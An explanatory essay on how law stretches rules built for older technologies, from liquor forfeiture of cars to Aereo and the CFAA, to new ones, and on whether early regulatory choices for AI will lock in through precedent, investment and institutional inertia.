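# Regulating new technologies with rules made for old ones, and how far today's choices will bind the governance of advanced AI

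## What a regulatory template is and how it passes to a new technology

A regulatory template is a set of legal duties, tests and institutions built for one technology and later reused for another. Courts and legislatures usually handle new technologies this way. In 1859 a California court had to decide whether a telegraph company was enough like the postal service to count as a common carrier, a business that must serve all customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Later courts and legislatures faced the same kind of question about cars, cable television and the internet, and they now face it about artificial intelligence.

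In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), the American law professors Crootof and Ard distinguish between stretching existing law by analogy, writing new law and, in rare cases, rethinking the whole legal regime. Lawyers and officials overwhelmingly prefer to stretch existing law because it takes less work, keeps them within familiar categories, and often lets them settle a case without first agreeing on what the law is for.

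This habit matters more than usual with AI because legislators are choosing frameworks while the technology is still changing fast. A rule they write for the models of 2026 may still be in force when far more capable systems arrive. How strongly the analogies they adopt now will constrain the governance of those later systems depends partly on what exactly they borrow.

### The parts of a template

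An American liquor law of 1864 is a good example of a regulatory template because it is short and the arrival of the car later showed its limits. Congress wanted to keep spirits out of "Indian country", the federal term for the lands of Native American nations. In *United States v. One Cadillac Eight Automobile*, Judge Sanford (1918) quoted most of the law's text, which contains all five parts of a template.

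The category is who or what the law covers, which here was the boats, teams, wagons and sleds that carried the liquor. The law imposed a duty not to bring liquor in. The test of compliance is the way to find out whether someone has kept the duty. In 1864 the test was crude, and an officer with reason to suspect a traveller simply searched the wagon for whisky. The institution combined Indian agents and the commanders of military posts, who searched and seized, with a court, which then heard the case. The remedy was forfeiture, with half the proceeds going to the informer and half to the United States.

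Drug law has the same parts. It relies on premarket approval, under which a maker cannot sell a product until it has shown a regulator that the product meets a set standard. The category is new drugs, the test is scientific evidence of safety, and the institution is the Food and Drug Administration.

A borrower can take some of the five parts without the others. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, combines hazard levels modeled on the US government's nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels with resident examiners modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The three main proposals on frontier AI in the US Congress also mix parts, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval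 before release, much as drug law does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The instruction to "regulate AI like medicines" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves open which part of drug law to apply to AI.

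### How an analogy carries a rule across

A legal analogy is the argument that a new thing should fall under an old rule because it resembles what the rule already covers in the respects that matter to that rule. Resemblance alone is not enough, since any two machines are alike in some respect. Crootof and Ard, building on the work of the legal scholar Jack Balkin, call these relevant traits a technology's legally salient characteristics. They may lie in its design, in what it enables people to do or in its social effects, and they vary from rule to rule. The fact that wagons and cars both have four wheels might matter to a rule about axles but not to a speed limit. A self-driving truck could reasonably be a "vehicle" under traffic law and a "servant" when a court decides whether the company behind it must pay for an accident.

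A man named Pablo drove whisky into Indian country in Montana, and the government asked a federal court to forfeit his car under the liquor law. In *United States v. One Automobile* (1916), Judge Bourquin refused. He reasoned that in 1864 a wagon was a plain wheeled vehicle pulled by animals, and that Congress had often distinguished wagons even from carts and carriages. Cars, with their engines and complicated structure, were the opposite of wagons. He accepted that the harm was the same whichever vehicle brought the whisky in, but held that a judge must find the intent of Congress in its language, not in the harm.

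So the salient characteristic for Bourquin was how the vehicle moved. A judge who thought the law was meant to punish people who carried liquor could have focused on the vehicle's capacity to carry it, and ordered the car forfeited. The two judges would disagree about the rule, though neither would be mistaken about cars.

*ABC v. Aereo*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2014, offered more candidates. Aereo let people watch broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme, a server assigned one antenna to that person alone, saved a personal copy of the broadcast and streamed it with a delay of a few seconds. The broadcasters sued because copyright owners have the exclusive right to "perform" their works publicly.

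The judgment, reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, contains three rival comparisons. Aereo's lawyers likened the service to a home antenna and a digital video recorder, which would mean that the company only supplied equipment and the viewer did the performing. Justice Stephen Breyer, for the majority, likened it to cable television, which does perform. Justice Antonin Scalia, for the three dissenters, likened it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. The shop does not itself infringe, because it does not choose what people copy, but a court might still hold it responsible for helping them infringe.

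The majority relied on the history of the Copyright Act. The Court had ruled in 1968, and again in 1974, that early cable systems did not perform the programmes they relayed, because they only improved a viewer's reception. Congress amended the Act in 1976 in large part to reject those rulings. Breyer therefore asked whether Aereo resembled the businesses that Congress had meant to cover. Cable systems transmitted constantly, whereas Aereo's antennas lay idle until a subscriber clicked, but he thought this difference meant nothing to viewers or broadcasters. Scalia thought the click settled the case because it showed that the subscriber, not the company, chose the content. He complained that the majority had improvised a "looks-like-cable-TV" standard in place of a rule. Both justices described the machine accurately, just as both possible readers of the wagon law would have described the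 car.

### Three routes of transfer

Both cases were decided by interpretation. When a dispute arises over a new technology, a court, or an agency that applies the rule, looks for a term in existing law that might cover it and uses the law's text or purpose to decide which characteristics matter. If the term fits, the old duties apply to the new technology. Interpreters can seldom choose which parts of the template to apply. If Bourquin had read "wagon" to include cars, the provisions for search, seizure and forfeiture would all have applied to cars.

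A legislature has more freedom because it can copy the text or structure of an older statute, often by cross-reference, and replace only the part that failed. Congress did this for cars on 2 March 1917, just over three months after the Montana ruling. As Judge Campbell (1917) explained in *United States v. One Buick Roadster Automobile*, a clause in a spending act added "automobiles or any other vehicles or conveyances" to the list and applied the old law's forfeiture procedure to them. Congress also dropped a protection that Bourquin had found in the old text, under which an innocent owner kept his share of the vehicle. King, who had lent $400 against the Buick, pleaded that any smuggling took place without his knowledge. Campbell called the law harsh but held that King's claim could not prevent the car's forfeiture.

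Lawmakers who borrow an institution also take on the limits of its authority, whether or not they have thought about them. The limits of the procedure that Congress kept soon mattered. In 1918 the government tried to use the new clause against a Cadillac that had allegedly carried liquor from Kentucky into Tennessee. Sanford dismissed the case. He held that the clause belonged to a law about Indian affairs and that the old procedure required seizure by particular officers, such as Indian agents and post commanders, whereas a marshal had seized the Cadillac.

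The remaining route is for an existing agency to decide that the technology falls within its mandate. The agency announces this or acts on it by accepting filings and demanding compliance, then defends its claim if someone challenges it in court. The dispute is more about who should be in charge than about how a duty is worded. Crootof and Ard use the term "institutional uncertainties" for doubts about which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to apply or update the law.

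An agency can also use the same power to keep a technology out. In 1976 Congress gave cable systems a compulsory licence along with their new liability. The licence let them retransmit broadcasts without the owners' consent if they paid a fee set by the government. After Aereo lost its case because it was too much like cable, it asked for the same licence. The US Copyright Office replied in July 2014 that the licence did not cover retransmission over the internet, according to *Aereo isn’t a cable company, U.S. Copyright Office says* (Lorenzetti, 2014). A New York court also rejected Aereo's argument, and the company filed for bankruptcy soon after, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

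FilmOn, a similar service, kept trying and persuaded one district judge in California, but the appeals court reversed him. Judge O'Scannlain (2017), in *Fox Television Stations v. Aereokiller*, found the statutory definition of a cable system ambiguous and deferred to the Copyright Office, which had long held its view and had refused FilmOn's filings. He saw no contradiction in treating such a service like cable for public performance but not for licensing. Congress had written the public performance clause to cover "any device or process", but it had defined cable systems in detail and created separate licences for satellite carriers. Both readings also protected copyright owners. Internet services were therefore left with cable's liability but not its licence. An agency's view would carry less weight in an American court today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring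 to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes.

### Which analogy fits, and whether any does

All three comparisons in *Aereo* led back to existing law. People often frame such disputes as a choice between two familiar things, such as whether a ride-hailing company is a taxi firm or a data company. Crootof and Ard contrast this framing with the question of whether any existing category fits. People who ask which analogy fits have already assumed that one does, so every answer available to them is an old regime, and the faults of the losing analogy make the winner look better than it is. Asking whether any analogy fits allows the answer "none", which is an argument for new law.

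Existing weapons law goes a long way toward settling how an army may use autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets independently. It is less help in deciding who is accountable when one malfunctions. The weapon acts independently, unlike a rifle, but it cannot fear punishment as a soldier can. The closest analogies are child soldiers and animals in combat, and international criminal law holds neither individually liable. Crootof has argued that only new law can close this gap.

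Judges also look for a fitting analogy because they must decide the case in front of them and usually have no power to create a new regime. The parties pick the framing that suits them. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* recounts that plaintiffs in lawsuits over AI image generators called the models sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of the training images. Critics replied that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The collage comparison supports a finding of infringement, while the inspector comparison supports fair use or the conclusion that copyright law does not govern training at all. Neither side needs a rule specifically for machine learning. In legislation, officials who call AI a product similarly imply that it belongs under product safety law, whether or not it fits well there.

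Asking whether any analogy fits is not always helpful, because people who look for novelty tend to find it and may overlook the ordinary business involved. A ride-hailing app is new, but the company still provides transport, and Crootof and Ard point out that many existing regulations apply to it.

### How long a borrowed rule lasts

Path dependence means that an early choice becomes harder to depart from later, for instance because firms have built their business around it. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that a framework stays in place even though most people would now choose another. Some early legal choices have persisted. Crootof and Ard note that treaties of 1930 and 1936, which hold submarines to the rules for surface warships, still formally bind their parties, although navies widely ignored those rules in the Second World War. Congress reversed other choices quickly, undoing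 the wagon ruling in three months and the first cable ruling in eight years.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by effects on society, unlike "frontier model", which means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such a change could alter the characteristics on which today's analogies rest. Some legislators have begun to draft laws with fast progress in mind. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal body require companies to limit how quickly their systems' capabilities grow, a duty with no obvious precedent in drug or wagon law. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace of progress.

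Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether to adapt older regulatory frameworks to AI. Some would leave AI largely to general law, such as liability law. Others would adapt a specific framework, such as drug approval or reactor licensing. Still others would write new rules because they think every available analogy omits something important. They also disagree about how long a borrowed framework would last. Some think early choices become harder to change as people come to depend on them, while others think sufficiently powerful AI would displace them anyway. How long frameworks last affects whether to borrow one, because a poor analogy that isn't replaced within a few years will govern systems that lawmakers did not have in mind when they chose it.

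## Whether to use general law, borrow a framework or write new rules

### General law

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), a conference talk, the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued that the law of cyberspace was not worth teaching as a separate subject. He pointed out that many court cases involve horses, but students who know contract and tort law can already deal with disputes over horse sales and kicks. He thought general law would also serve for computer networks. He warned that legislators are especially prone to error when a technology is changing fast, and advised them to keep the general rules clear and let people bargain.

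Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that law is only one of four things that constrain behaviour, along with social norms, prices and what he called architecture, the physical or technical set-up in which people act. On the internet the architecture is code, which people can rewrite. A general rule against selling pornography to children worked in shops, where the seller could usually see that a customer was a child, but it failed online in the 1990s because websites had no way to detect this. Legislators could respond by requiring changes to the code, such as software that signals to websites that a user is a child.

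Lessig showed that a general rule can lose its effect when the underlying technology changes, but his reply leaves open whether legislators know enough to improve on existing code. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks they seldom do. He argues that contract, tort, fraud and consumer protection law already cover most of what people fear from AI. A fake countdown timer on a shopping site, for instance, is deceptive under consumer law however the seller made it. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that defamation law works similarly, because liability has always depended on whether someone was to blame for releasing a false and damaging statement, not on whether a person composed the words. Dickinson prefers broad standards such as reasonable care to precise rules because judges can apply them to machines that nobody had in mind.

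Dickinson takes his argument about knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek. To write a good rule for self-driving cars, legislators would need to know how the sensors and software perform, how people in different towns drive, how much risk each of them accepts, and what the local roads and weather are like. Experts could in principle gather the technical facts, but nobody can gather the rest, since people often don't know their own preferences until they have to choose. A law against political deepfakes might protect some voters from deception and also deter some good parody, and Dickinson sees no way for a legislature to find out which effect is larger.

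His other main argument is about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the officials who are supposed to regulate it. A large technology company cares far more about the wording of a rule than any single voter does, and knows more about the technology than the officials drafting the rule. The officials ask the company for advice, and it recommends standards that resemble its own practices and that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Dickinson's example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed through a statute to head it off, relying partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson accepts that the act still gave users meaningful new rights, which is in tension with his conclusion that the alternative to existing law is whatever Google would like the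 law to be.

#### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Dickinson's fullest case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers who broke into sensitive systems. The act made it a crime to access such a computer without authorization or to "exceed authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", which covers essentially every machine connected to the internet. Meanwhile, computers became common in daily life. An employee whose contract allowed her to use a computer only for work could now, on one reading of the act, commit a federal crime by checking her personal email. Companies used the act in ordinary business disputes, and prosecutors could apply it to almost any misconduct that involved a computer.

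Appeals courts disagreed about that reading for years, until the Supreme Court settled the question in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a licence plate for private reasons in a database that his department's policy let him use only for work. The Court held by six votes to three that people exceed their authorized access only when they obtain information that is off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. The majority worried that the government's reading would turn millions of people into criminals. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas objected to using the computer habits of 2021 to decide what Congress had found plausible in the 1980s.

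The act came to govern far more than it was meant to, but I would not blame its specificity, since "authorization" is a broad idea rooted in trespass law.

Dickinson himself likens the amended act to a federal claim for trespass to property. The act's breadth let employers and prosecutors stretch it, and the judges he trusts to adapt the law took 35 years to settle how far it reached. Courts have made similar mistakes with judge-made law. As Crootof and Ard recount, American judges applied "trespass to chattels", an old tort about interference with movable property, to spam email, but also to useful web crawlers and non-commercial messages.

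Another weakness of general law is that it mostly acts after someone has suffered harm. Dickinson defends this order, and would let innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes an injury, then have the courts hold the innovator to account. His position is persuasive for a misleading checkout page, whose victims can get their money back, but much less so for harm that is irreversible or costs more than the company could pay. Crootof and Ard think that significant or irreversible threats justify precaution. They also draw a point against permissive rules from public choice theory, the source of Dickinson's capture argument. If the law starts out permissive, the people harmed by a technology have to campaign for change, and they may be scattered and badly organized. Dickinson and Frazier concede part of this, and would accept narrow, temporary statutes on top of the common law where AI creates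 truly novel, systemic risks.

### Borrowing a specialized regime

People who favour borrowing can also argue from uncertainty. If legislators can't foresee how AI will develop, they can at least use procedures that officials have already tried on other hazards. An agency that has licensed dangerous things for decades knows which documents to ask for and which decisions will hold up in court. Companies can read its past cases to estimate what it will require. The agency also has inspectors, a budget and some public acceptance, which a new body would have to build up.

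Borrowing is also usually quicker, especially in international law. *AI is Like…*, a survey from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that amending a treaty can be slow and difficult. Many governments would rather apply norms they have already accepted to a new problem such as cyberwar.

Researchers have mostly picked models for AI regulation by intuition. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searches more systematically by scoring US federal agencies on five features that an AI regulator might need. It counts restrictive terms and terms about assessing risk and uncertainty in each agency's regulations, and measures expertise by the share of staff with doctorates. It also checks each agency's largest fines since 2000 to see how often the agency punished companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

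The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the Federal Reserve's score on one of the two scales Anderson-Samways and colleagues used. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration also reached the top 5 percent, though several financial regulators scored higher. Word counts are a crude measure, and the researchers offer the results as candidates for further study, not as endorsements. But their method has a clear advantage over intuition, because it selects agencies for experience with a type of problem, such as uncertain risks or powerful companies, whether or not the technologies look alike. An AI model has little else in common with a chemical pollutant, for example, but experts they interviewed pointed out that many environmental rules, such as those on possible carcinogens, also deal with highly uncertain or infrequent harms.

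How lawmakers borrow determines how much of this experience AI regulation would inherit. If a court applies an existing statute to AI, the statute's case law applies too. An existing agency that takes on AI can use its current staff, but a new agency that copies the Environmental Protection Agency's procedures does not get that agency's scientists. Even existing staff may not be much help, since an inspector who can judge the safety of a reactor has no particular training in judging a language model. Dickinson cites a 2025 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, noted a severe shortage of federal employees with AI expertise.

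### Rules written for the technology

The main argument for new rules is that borrowed ones can fit badly. Crootof and Ard's clearest example is the submarine. Under the rules for surface warships, before sinking an enemy merchant ship, a captain had to make sure its passengers and crew were safe. A cruiser could take them aboard or escort the ship to port. The treaties of 1930 and 1936 imposed the same duty on submarines, which had no room for another ship's crew and could not safely escort an enemy vessel into a nearby port. Navies could comply only by giving up most attacks on merchant shipping, which helps explain why so many ignored the rule in wartime.

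A submarine is enough like a cruiser for many legal purposes, but this rule depended on space on board, which submarines lacked. Ignorance may not be the whole explanation, however. Britain had proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, and a government that wanted to get rid of them had little reason to object to a rule that submarines could hardly follow. Governments also might not have agreed on anything better, since a rule written for submarines would have had to settle what their crews owed to people they could not rescue.

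Crootof and Ard see a similar danger in debates over whether AI researchers should publish work that others could misuse. Supporters of openness often borrow from software security, where researchers disclose a flaw so that someone can fix it. Software is relatively easy to patch, but if a published AI method helps people commit fraud or spread propaganda, there may be no comparable fix, and publication could help attackers more than defenders.

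*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that every inherited category misclassifies advanced AI, and calls the habit of reaching for one the "analogy trap". In the paper's view, product safety rules focus on particular uses of a system when it enters the market, after its developer has made the main choices about design and capability. Rules modelled on those for online platforms give individuals rights to complain but do little about changes in what a whole society reads and believes. Testing regimes borrowed from aviation or nuclear power assume that engineers can specify the risks in advance, which is hard for systems that adapt. The paper proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. The category describes what the systems do, and the paper takes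 no position on whether AI is conscious.

They object in part that borrowed categories contradict each other, and they compare AI with Bitcoin, which American law treats as property for tax and as a commodity for market regulation. This is less of a problem than they suggest, because a tax authority and a market regulator classify Bitcoin for different purposes. Their stronger point is that if product, platform and infrastructure rules all apply mainly after a developer has built a system, adding more of them will not cover decisions made during development.

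Their own proposal also borrows heavily, taking the separation of powers and federalism from constitutional law. They accept that policymakers often draw on established frameworks successfully. So new rules are rarely new in every part, and the people writing them still face Dickinson's objections about limited knowledge and industry influence. Agencies are also slow to revise their rules. The case for new rules is strongest where no existing duty fits, as with the SAFE AI Act's proposed power to limit how fast a system's capabilities grow.

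### Whether analogies change decisions

The choice between these positions matters less if people decide what they want first and then look for an analogy to support it, as they certainly do some of the time. Labour advocates compare gig workers to employees, while the companies that hire them prefer to call them independent contractors. Social media firms resist the label "media company", which could bring them under different rules.

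The best-known evidence that metaphors change minds is *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), in which Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both. In the first experiment, with just under 500 participants, about three-quarters of the "beast" group proposed tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of the "virus" group. Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. LawAI points out in its survey that most participants in both groups still proposed enforcement.

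*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Gerard Steen and colleagues, 2014) reported four follow-up experiments that found no effect of the metaphor. Steen's team added a version of the report with neither metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked participants about their preferences before they read anything. Reading about crime made participants favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 that public opinion about crime policy had shifted since their original study, and reported new experiments in which the metaphor did have an effect. The size of any effect remains in doubt, and it probably depends on the issue and on the answers participants can choose from.

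Later writers have often ignored these doubts. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, calls well-chosen metaphors highly persuasive and cites Thibodeau and Boroditsky among his evidence. He also complains that researchers use the word "frame" for several different things and so attribute the effects of one to another. This warning is useful for research on AI, where some experiments change only the wording of a text and others change the information it contains.

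In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 American participants questions about AI before and after they read several pages on the subject. Most of them read about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions that differed only in whether the wording made the systems sound human. For example, one version of a passage referred to how models "think" and make decisions, while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. With the results for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures, which included loss of human control and responsibility for harm, and was inconclusive on the other.

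A separate group of 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session could change at least some opinions. Hou and colleagues caution that human-like language might still have an effect over longer periods. The evidence on responsibility is also mixed, since *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports that such language does influence whom readers hold responsible.

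Experiments that change the content of a message find clearer effects on policy views. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) surveyed a representative US sample of 2,142 people. Those who read positive messages about AI's environmental impact became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. In an earlier national survey, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people supported AI more when it was presented as social progress than when it was presented as a Pandora's box. Pictures of friendly or menacing machines made no difference.

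Legislators respond to stories too. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, found that narratives about AI persuaded US state legislators as much as expert information did. None of these experiments tested whether legislators choose different rules when told that AI is like a medicine than when told that it is like a reactor, which is the comparison that matters most here.

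Even if such an experiment found no effect, analogies would still matter in court. The comparison with cable television decided the *Aereo* case because Congress had made services of that kind liable, and the comparison would have decided it even if the justices had disliked the metaphor. Companies and campaigners put forward analogies that suit their interests, and they fight over them because an analogy that a court or legislature adopts binds even people who find it unconvincing.

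The choice of analogy for AI is still wide open. LawAI's non-exhaustive survey lists 55 comparisons that people have used, grouped by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Different comparisons direct policymakers' attention to different issues.

| AI compared with | Issues the comparison brings forward |
|---|---|
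| An ordinary IT product | Procurement and product safety rules |
| A foundation for other systems | Errors that spread to later models, and the developer's liability for them |
| An animal | Responsibility for a being that acts on its own but with limited competence |
| A weapon | The laws of war, proliferation and terrorism |
| Electricity | Use across the whole economy and effects on inequality |
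| A pollutant | Damage to the quality of online information |

Many of the 55 comparisons have no body of law behind them. Calling AI an alien mind or a mirror of humanity may influence a debate, but legislators have no statute on either to copy. Products, weapons and pollutants already have statutes, agencies and decades of cases, so comparing AI to them has an advantage that has little to do with how well the comparison describes AI.

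## The case that early legal choices bind later ones

Some political scientists and legal scholars argue that once lawmakers choose an existing framework, it becomes harder to abandon. Each year, more people living under a rule have a reason to keep it, so the rule can outlast the reasons for adopting it.

### Increasing returns

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) limits the term "path dependence" to processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely. Scholars often use the term more loosely, to mean little more than that history matters.

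He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second is two in three, and if that is red too, the chance on the third is three in four. The first draw moves the share of red balls by about 17 percentage points, but the hundredth moves it by less than one. The share eventually settles, but nobody can predict at what level, and a second run would probably settle at a different one.

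Pierson took from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that make early choices of technology hard to reverse: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from using what others use, and a need to choose the option that seems likely to win. Another economist, Douglass North, had argued that institutions meet the same conditions. A licensing regime for AI models probably would too. It would be expensive to set up, and its staff and the companies it covered would learn how to use it. Firms would want similar paperwork in every market, and investors would plan around whichever regime they expected to last.

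Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that avoidable mistakes of this kind often persist in markets, because an investor can make money by paying for a switch to a recognizably better option. Pierson replied that politics has no good equivalent. Nobody can patent a better statute, and people can seldom leave a badly run regulator for a rival. A switch also hurts politicians now, while its benefits tend to arrive in someone else's term. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on a shortfall in the pension system that would be another person's problem in 2010.

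Pierson accepts that governments can sometimes change course where markets cannot, because they can order everyone to switch at once. The British government did this with metric units. But he thinks that switch was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was coordination, so it is weak evidence of how easily governments can change rules that whole industries have come to depend on.

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His examples include an early British royal commission on motor cars, which worried most about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

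Collingridge wrote about controlling technologies, so applying his dilemma to law extends his argument. Legislators who write a rule early have the same poor information, and once firms have built their products around the rule, correcting it becomes expensive as well. This doesn't justify waiting, because the technology meanwhile becomes entrenched under whatever law already applies to it.

### Precedent

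When a judge follows an earlier decision, the new ruling gives later judges another decision to follow. *Path Dependence in the Law* (Hathaway 2001) finds three kinds of path dependence in the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case. The first is increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more likely. The second resembles evolution, with long stable periods interrupted by bursts of change that still have to build on existing law. The third arises because the outcome can depend on the order in which courts consider competing alternatives.

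In a made-up example of how order can matter, three judges must decide whether to treat a chatbot's advice as a product, a publication or the work of a professional adviser. The first judge ranks them in that order. The second prefers publication, then adviser, then product, and the third prefers adviser, then product, then publication. If the first case is a choice between product and publication, product wins by two votes to one, then loses to adviser in a later case. If the first case is instead a choice between publication and adviser, publication wins, then loses to product in a later case. The law therefore depends on the order of the cases even though the judges' opinions stay the same, and precedent discourages the judges from going back to the option they rejected first.

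Precedent may also make judges less likely to notice that circumstances have changed. *The Path Dependence of the Law*, a chapter on an essay by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, points out that judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision. A judge who accepts that a language model is just another product might never ask whether the reasons for product law apply to it. Hathaway concludes that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful.

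The same pattern can develop outside the courts. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has built up much of American privacy policy through individual cases. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* warns that this case-by-case approach can close off policy options. The commission has sometimes ordered companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, but even a new remedy like this can leave the old theory of harm in place.

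Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When Common Law Ages*, tried to measure the pull of precedent in nearly four million American court opinions from 1800 to 2000. They looked at how later judges cited each opinion. If later judges cite it together with the older cases it relied on, it has continued a line of precedent, and if they cite it without them, it has displaced the older cases. The score is

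D = (later cases citing only the opinion − later cases citing both) / all relevant later cases.

A score near 1 means an almost complete break. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, scores 0.03. *Brown v. Board of Education*, which struck it down in public schools in 1954, scores 0.33, compared with an average of about 0.1 for its time.

The average score fell steeply in the nineteenth century and then began to level off. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges now have too much law to rework. The number of published cases grew roughly as the population to the power 1.74, so when the population doubled, the number of cases more than tripled. They also point to political polarization, which may lead judges to rely on precedent as neutral ground. Changes in citation habits could produce a similar decline, because the more cases an opinion cites, the more likely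 later judges are to cite one of them along with it. But the decline remained after several adjustments for this.

The exceptions are at least as relevant to AI. Federal courts broke with precedent more often in the 1870s, as they dealt with the aftermath of the Civil War, and Lee and colleagues think that inventions such as the telephone and the phonograph contributed through patent law. The Supreme Court also became more disruptive at times in the late twentieth century. So precedent may constrain the average judge quite a lot while a few powerful courts can still depart from it.

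Stanford Law School's *Evolution of Common Law Systems* summarizes research on 760,000 federal opinions from 1790 to 2024. The research found that hundreds of small clusters of cases that cite one another appear every decade, and over 90 percent of them disappear within twenty years. Yet every major field of law has a line of citations that lasts at least a century. Clusters tend to last if they spread early across many courts, while support from the Supreme Court or a few large courts matters less. This evidence suggests that most of the first rulings about AI will have little lasting influence, but an analogy that many courts adopt early is more likely to endure.

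### Investment, institutions and copying

Statutes don't depend on precedent in the same way, because a legislature can repeal one whenever it has the votes. But repeal can become less attractive once people have adapted to a statute. A company that has designed its products, contracts and record-keeping around a rule loses part of that investment if the rule changes, so it may defend a rule it originally opposed. This effect depends on people expecting the rule to last. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, political scientists who study how long American laws last, wrote in a research proposal reproduced by Grantome, a grants database, that people who expect Congress to revise or repeal a law soon will not invest in complying with it.

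Lock-in could be weaker for AI if companies expect a law to be out of date in two years. They would then have good reason to comply as cheaply as they can and to avoid building anything that depends on it, so they would have less to lose when legislators replace it.

A regulatory template also creates jobs. An agency hires inspectors who know its tests, and companies hire lawyers and compliance staff who know what the agency accepts. Consultants and auditors sell that knowledge, and universities may start to teach it. These people often have sincere reasons to prefer the framework they understand, since a replacement would at first lead to mistakes that the old one no longer causes. Legislators also consult them when considering reform.

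Groups that gain from a rule can use the gains to protect it. Pierson adds that political authority is special because its holders can change the rules in ways that increase their own power, so a small early advantage can grow. Organized groups also tend to stay organized. He cites research by the political scientist Theda Skocpol on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population. Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades. The count leaves out groups that never became large, so it shows how long successful groups last more than how often groups succeed.

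Opponents of a rule then have to get past the legislature's veto points, the stages at which someone can block a bill. A federal law in the United States normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and most bills in effect need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Political scientists generally expect systems with more veto points to produce fewer and more moderate laws. Legislators sometimes add obstacles because they fear what their rivals will do with an agency after the next election.

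The same veto points also make it hard to pass a law where none exists. Congress has not yet passed any of its main proposals on frontier AI, so for now the veto points preserve a system in which general law and state law mostly govern it.

Even when a statute lets an agency update its own rules, the agency may be slow to do so. Thomas McGarity, an American law professor, argued in 1992 that federal rulemaking had "ossified" because courts demanded detailed answers to objections, and presidents and Congress had added requirements for economic and other analysis. An agency that had spent years getting a rule through was reluctant to reopen it, and might prefer informal guidance. Agencies must also justify withdrawing a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the US road safety regulator had not given adequate reasons for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts.

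The evidence for ossification in general is weaker than is often assumed. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined federal rules from several decades and found that agencies still issued many of them fairly quickly. McGarity's argument fits best where a rule is expensive, technically complicated and likely to end up in court, as most binding rules for frontier AI probably would be.

A legal framework becomes harder to abandon when other countries copy it. Many countries, including Brazil, have modelled their data protection laws on the European Union's. The EU also allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it considers essentially equivalent to its own, so a government that wants this status has a reason to keep its law close to the EU's. Companies that sell in several of these countries prefer to follow one set of procedures. However, copying constrains those countries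 more than the EU, which can amend its own law without anyone else's permission.

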